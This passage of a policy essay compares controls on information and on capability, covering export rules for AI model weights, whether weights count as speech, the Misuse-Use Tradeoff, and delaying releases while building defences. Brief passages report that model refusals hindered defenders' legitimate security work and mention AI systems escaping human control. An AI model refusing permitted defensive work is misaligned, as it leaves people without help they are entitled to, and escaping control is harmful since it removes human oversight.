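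The Diffusion Rule didn't require a licence for published weights. BIS described this as consistent with its general practice, and it resembles the usual exclusion for published information. The 1990s encryption rules, by contrast, controlled a program even after people abroad had copies. The Diffusion Rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, however much computing had gone into them, since restricting a model makes little sense if anyone can download a better one.

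As a result, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them for everybody. This gap probably mattered less than it seems, because companies that spend heavily on training usually want to sell access. The rule was mainly about theft and diversion to foreign governments, and it wouldn't have done much about individuals misusing open models.

The threshold was also a crude guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold, and the weaker Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, well above it. Several leading Chinese open models from late 2025 and early 2026 used only about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴.

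### Withdrawal, and the position now

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Formally removing the rule took another year and a half. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule, apparently meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the decision not to enforce it counted as a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

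In mid-November 2026 BIS issued a new rule that formally rescinds the old one, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. It was due to take effect on publication, expected on 19 November according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule concentrates on hardware and requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, even if the data centres are outside those countries.

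"Large" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing power, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Many open models can run on one or two servers with eight such chips each. The rule could therefore slow the training of future models but will hardly affect someone running an existing one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

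The rescission of the Diffusion Rule removes the American export control written specifically for model weights, but it doesn't rule out orders about particular models. The June order to Anthropic even covered access to a hosted service, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted.

Open models also appear to be outside the government's voluntary safety review of advanced models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). This seems backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake after release, while reviewing an open model is useful mainly before release.

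Many of the leading open models come from China, where American licensing has little reach, but China may restrict them itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including some large models and their weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the criteria include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Access through APIs would mostly remain unrestricted. Most of the Chinese models in Epoch AI's data fall far below the computing threshold, so the ranking test could matter more. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the effect on published weights will depend on the final wording.

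### Whether weights are speech or a machine

A new American law requiring permission to publish weights would raise the question of whether weights are speech, which also arose for encryption code and gun files. Vagle (2026) considers the answer unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The Third Circuit's 2026 test for functional code, described in the section on gun files, offers one way to decide. Krause did not discuss weights in the opinion that set out the test, and no court appears to have applied it to them. The following table is therefore an analysis of how the arguments might go.

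| Factor in the test | For treating weights as a machine | For treating weights as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Nobody writes the numbers line by line, and people can't read them as they read source code | Specialists can analyse them to learn how a model works |
| Use in context | Most people load the file and run it | Researchers examine, alter and compare models |
| Who communicates with whom | The file gives a computer numbers to calculate with | One researcher may send it to another to share a result |
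| Purpose | To produce answers, programs or designs | To let others check and build on scientific work |
| What it communicates | Almost nothing to an ordinary reader | Findings about the model, and perhaps its developers' choices |

On the first two factors, weights look more like object code than source code. They are further from ordinary writing than Bernstein's encryption program, which other cryptographers could read. A company that publishes weights so that customers can run a chatbot would probably struggle to show expressive use. A university team that releases a small model with a paper explaining what can be learned from its weights would have a better claim. But, as with gun files, people can download the same file to use it or to study it.

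The fourth factor is harder to apply to a language model than to a gun file, because a printer uses the file to make an object, while a language model often produces words. If the government restricted weights because of what the model might tell people, a court could see the law as aimed at the content of speech and require a stronger justification. A law aimed at the model's ability to break into computers would avoid some of this difficulty. Evo 2 falls between a gun file and a language model because its output is a genetic sequence that a scientist can study or order from a supplier.

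If weights count as speech, the government could still restrict them with a good enough reason, as the film studios' victory over Eric Corley showed. If they don't, publishers would lose First Amendment protection for the file itself, though a paper describing the model would keep it. Other courts might also reject the Third Circuit's approach and give code more protection from the start.

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. These could include the safeguards that the encryption licensing rules lacked. A deadline for officials to decide would be especially important for weights, because if permission takes a year, the model may by then be weaker than several that anyone can download.

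## The arguments for regulating information and capability differently

American law usually restricts materials and machines more tightly than the information about how to use them. The strength of the reasons for this depends on features that vary a lot between the eight cases. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the legal column covers only American law.

| Case | Are the means scarce? | Who supplies them? | Can anyone recognise a harmful use? | Cost to lawful users | Legal protection of the information | Can anyone undo a mistaken release? |
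|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very | Governments and a few licensed plants | Often, by measuring stocks | Low for most people | Limited by statute, never fully tested | Designs no, material sometimes |
| Explosives and drugs | Mostly not | Many shops, fewer wholesalers | Rarely from one purchase | Moderate and widespread | Strong for published recipes, unless the publisher intends a crime | Recipes no, but sales can stop |
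| Encryption | No | Anyone with the code | Hardly ever | High | Fairly strong for source code | No |
| Printed guns | Not very | Sellers of general-purpose printers | Sometimes, from the shape | Moderate, or high if printers block the wrong jobs | Disputed | Files no, but police can seize guns |
| Pathogens and DNA | Skill is, DNA less so | Dozens of DNA companies | Often, for known sequences | Low for most laboratories | Largely untested for research papers | Not if a virus spreads |
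| Models that answer | Depends on the harm | A few leading companies, plus open models | Rarely from one question | High for some specialists | Disputed | Answers no, but a host can fix the model |
| Agents | Often not | The same | More often, because a host sees the actions | High for some security staff | Untested | A host can stop the agent, but damage may remain |
| Open weights | Not after training | Anyone with a copy | Not in private use | High under a ban | Untested | No |

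Nuclear weapons are the best case for controlling the means because fissile material is scarce, few organisations produce it, and inspectors can measure it. No other case has all three advantages. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nuclear technology also has clear lines between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

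### Free inquiry

Scientists publish their work so that others can find errors in it and build on it, and voters can't judge a policy if its details are secret. The encryption rules of the 1990s are the best example of the harm secrecy can do. Daniel Bernstein needed to publish his code to explain his research, and some people in his field censored themselves in response to the rules. The argument is weakest for the centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands, because hardly anyone outside the industry needed them for research or debate, and they helped Pakistan make its own bomb material.

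Bostrom describes two ways to respond to the harm that true information can do. Universities could give up their unquestioning commitment to knowledge and decide which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede. Scholars tend to favour their own fields, so outsiders would have to help decide. Alternatively, society could keep a general commitment to open inquiry and accept some harm because this approach works better on balance. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two, but he suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment may itself be an information hazard. If people excuse convenient exceptions, they may weaken fragile habits of seeking and reporting the truth, a risk he calls a norm hazard.

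He also lists milder responses than censorship. A government can spend less on discovering something, or publish more when the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth. He thinks the best response in many cases is to do nothing, because society may still invest too little in information even after counting the harms.

Bostrom's account lists harms, so it can't show that officials would restrict the right things. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and therefore tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger, even militarily. His suspicion of officials is a good argument against broad secrecy, such as a rule that makes a private citizen's own calculations secret as soon as they are made, but a weaker argument against keeping a few centrifuge drawings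 secret.

Lawyers disagree about whether the right to free speech covers text that no person wrote. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that it doesn't, and that effective safety laws will have to limit what models may "say". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case largely on the public's right to receive information, and warns that without protection the government could dictate what models can and must say. If Salib is right, a government could restrict a chatbot's answer more easily than a printed manual containing the same words.

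### Defensive uses

Defenders often need the same information as attackers, as Hugging Face found when restrictions on American models hindered its investigation of the July 2026 attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in complaining about refusals, but the complaint fits what happened to Hugging Face.

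The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a longer-running example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems, and the tools became a core part of defence.

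The argument that publishing helps defenders is weakest for the two bird flu papers, because many affected countries monitored their poultry too slowly to use the details. Publishing therefore helps most in fields like software, where a defender who learns of a weakness can often fix it within days.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Restricting information after its release often achieves little. The government gave up its case against *The Progressive* once a newspaper printed another account of the hydrogen bomb. The argument is even stronger for open weights, since each copy of a model works as well as the original. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce refusals. It concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear verification are no longer sufficient.

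But people don't always use the copies that are available. PGP was free online throughout the 1990s, yet most people abroad used the weak encryption in their browsers. The futility argument is therefore convincing about skilled and determined people, and less so about those who take whatever is easiest to get. It also doesn't apply before the first release, when the permanence of published information is a reason for more care.

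### Closeness to harm

A control that acts late can use better evidence, because the person has already revealed more of their plan. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide the route to harm into a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. They count AI models as capabilities, along with materials and equipment. They think restrictions on capabilities tend to be blunt because such restrictions act so long before the harm, and that this is partly why the police mostly pursue crimes after they happen.

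Regulating a step close to the harm helps only if somebody is in a position to notice that step, so this argument fits explosives precursors well but printed guns badly. A seller of precursors can notice one customer's strange order. Printing a gun is much closer to the crime than downloading the file, but it happens in a private home, where the police usually can't see it.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

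Almost any control that prevents misuse also prevents some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it with two ratios:

Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm that a control prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. (The source text inverts this fraction at one point, but its equation is correct.) If the product of the two ratios is above one, the harm the control prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys, before counting the expense of running it.

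Targetedness depends partly on how well a control distinguishes misuse from legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, a detection ratio of about 2.9. If a false positive reduced the benefit of a legitimate use by the same proportion as a true positive reduced the harm of a misuse, the tool would be worth using only where misuse did at least about a third as much harm as legitimate use did good.

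In an invented case, an AI model's help with biology is worth $10 million a year to honest users, and misuse causes an expected $2 million of harm. The Value Ratio, which is the harm divided by the benefit, is 0.2.

| Invented control | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Tradeoff | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all biology questions | 90% ($1.8 million) | 100% ($10 million) | 0.18 | −$8.2 million |
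| Check who the users are | 60% ($1.2 million) | 2% ($0.2 million) | 6 | $1.0 million |
| Screen DNA orders | 50% ($1.0 million) | 0.1% ($0.01 million) | 100 | $0.99 million |

Screening has by far the best ratio, but checking users has almost the same net gain. The ratio measures how blunt a control is, and a government also needs to know how much good the control does in total.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when later interventions aren't enough, the potential harm is high, and a targeted restriction is available. One of their examples is a 2021 experiment in which two researchers adapted a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules. The program listed more than 40,000 within hours. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only as a hosted service, with filters and records. But they expect controls outside AI, such as having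 chemical synthesis companies check orders, to matter even more.

The biggest problem with the framework is that its most important number, the chance of a disaster, is unknown. Suppose the $2 million in the example stands for a 1 in 500 chance of a billion-dollar disaster. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $20 million, and even refusing all biology questions passes the test, with a ratio of 1.8. A tenfold error is quite possible. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, a nearly ninetyfold difference. The framework is more reliable for spam or fraud, where misuse is common enough to measure.

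### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that an AI model may be a poor place for a control that works better with more context. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about a deadline. The harm is in the page or file, which the model that wrote the email never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to help only by refusing to write emails. Defenders can check the page or file with email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

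They say the same about biology, since most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. They want tests of models to focus on early warning of what attackers will be able to do, so that others can prepare, and they argue that outside groups should lead this testing because a developer has little incentive to discover a misuse it can't prevent. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. They also think a host can detect misuse more easily by reviewing hundreds of an account's past requests together than by judging each one as it arrives.

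Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay argues for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A policy that depends on keeping models away from attackers has a single point of failure, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. Better DNA screening or hospital security would help wherever an attack came from. They admit that resilience needs action by many agencies and organisations, and that the US government isn't very good at coordinating them.

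Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Agents have made this reply stronger, because the host of an agent that writes the email, builds the false page and collects the passwords can see the whole attack, including the context that was missing in 2024. The host can't see all of this if the attacker splits the work between services or runs an open model privately.

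Defences outside the model also depend on organisations that change slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. If that holds for misuse, attackers may start using a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital waits for next year's budget to update its defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. In their 2024 essay, they conceded that outside defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that no legal tool makes developers pay their share.

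### Harms with no scarce input

The case for controlling the means to act assumes that an attacker has to get something scarce. Computer intrusion is the clearest exception, because the attacker needs nothing that a seller could refuse to supply. The target's own security is still an obstacle, but restricting the AI model is the main option left for stopping the attacker earlier.

This argument does not apply to every harm that AI might assist. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had language models, equipment and supplies, but nearly all of them failed to complete the core tasks. Automated laboratories could sell the skill the novices lacked, but they could also refuse customers.

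A future weapon that needed only common materials and a spare room would be much harder to control. Watching the inputs would mean watching almost everyone, so restricting the AI models that could design the weapon might be the less intrusive policy. None of the physical weapons in the eight cases is that easy to make on a catastrophic scale.

### Leaks and single failures

Controls on means can also be evaded. Nearly all the DNA suppliers that researchers tested in 2024 shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus. According to an article in Lawfare, screening of DNA orders may also miss new proteins designed by AI, a gap that software updates have only partly closed.

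Material controls can delay an attacker by years even if they leak, and Iraq is the strongest example. It ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors missed, yet by 1991 it still hadn't produced enough material for one bomb. Replacing a leaky material control with a control on information only helps if the information control leaks less, which is unlikely once copies are in circulation.

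Control failures are less tolerable when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A control with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 years. If an attacker must get past two such controls in the same year, and they fail independently, the chance of this being possible at least once in 50 years is about 0.5%. This is a good argument for restricting both information and the means to act on it where a pathogen could spread from person to person.

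The same reasoning can also justify far too many restrictions, which was the weakness of Judge Warren's ruling on the hydrogen bomb article. Almost any restriction looks reasonable if the possible harm is large enough and nobody asks how likely the restriction is to prevent it.

### What delay is worth

Restricting information may be worthwhile even if it will eventually fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts restrictions as a way to gain a short delay, but rejects trying to keep dangerous models from ever spreading. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models.

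Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous virus. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can find their developers by looking for very large computing clusters. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Suppose reaching that level costs $100 million at first, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it costs about $1.2 million, and after six less than $140,000. The government would have to watch a few large companies at first, then thousands of small ones, and eventually individuals.

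She compares this to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land. The system would become more invasive and less effective over time.

Toner wants governments to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when such models are widely available. They could use it to improve DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their systems. She also supports lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

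The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows the value of a delay. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used private access to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, and suggests that a few weeks may have been enough. A delay can also do damage, as when the encryption export rules left ordinary users abroad with weak security for years.

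Leicht and Phillips-Robins also give the best reply to Toner. Vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take much longer to prepare than a software fix, and a government can't withdraw an open model if the defences are late. With open models only months behind closed ones, defenders who wait for a dangerous biological model to appear will probably run out of time. This makes a longer delay more valuable in biology than in cybersecurity, even if the delay can't last. Toner admits the buffer may be too short. She also thinks it has already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should start. Leicht and Phillips-Robins likewise want governments to start on screening, disease monitoring and stockpiles now.

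They add that a government with no defences ready is more likely to react with a ban. The order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 came less than two weeks after the White House set up a voluntary review.

### When one control can replace the other

Controls on information and controls on capability are substitutes in the sense that each prevents more harm when the other fails. In the invented example from the first section, removing online instructions prevented one harm a year before sellers began licensing buyers, and only a quarter of a harm a year afterward. Similarly, licensing prevents 15 harms a year instead of 7.5 if a chatbot makes perfect instructions available to everyone. As AI weakens controls on information about pathogens, checking DNA orders therefore prevents more harm.

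Nuclear weapons are close to the extreme case. As long as a country has no fissile material, keeping bomb designs secret hardly affects when it gets a weapon.

A substitute can still be worth having as insurance. Suppose licensing breaks down completely in one year out of five. Removal then prevents 0.25 harms in a year when licensing works and one harm in a year when it fails, for an average of 0.4 per year. At $1 million a year, removal costs $2.5 million per harm prevented, down from $4 million when licensing always works. The government that valued preventing a harm at $3 million, and so only licensed buyers, should now use both licensing and removal.

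### When each control makes the other more useful

Two controls are complements when each makes the other more valuable. Delaying a model's release and building defences against it often work this way. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a crucial complement to modifying what AI systems can do.

Suppose a government needs 12 months to set up reliable DNA screening, and starts work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, the country is exposed for eight months. Holding the open model back for another six months cuts the exposure to two. But if nobody is building the screening system, the same delay only postpones the exposure, which then continues indefinitely. Starting the work six months earlier would also cut the exposure to two months, without restricting anyone's model.

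Information and material controls can also provide better evidence together than either does alone. In the earlier example of a million people buying a chemical, 20 of them dangerous, sellers reported about 625 innocent buyers for every dangerous one. Suppose that every buyer also discusses the project with a chatbot, and that its operator flags 80% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others, just as the sellers do. If the two make their mistakes independently, about 13 dangerous people and 100 innocent ones will appear on both lists. The police would have to check about eight innocent people for each dangerous one.

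The real improvement would be smaller, because someone who builds amateur rockets is likely to worry both the seller and the chatbot company. The method would also require companies to compare people's private conversations with their purchases. A less intrusive version would compare the records only after a seller had reported somebody and a judge had approved the search. The police would still have to start with all of the roughly 10,000 reports from sellers, but the conversations could help them decide which buyers to investigate further.
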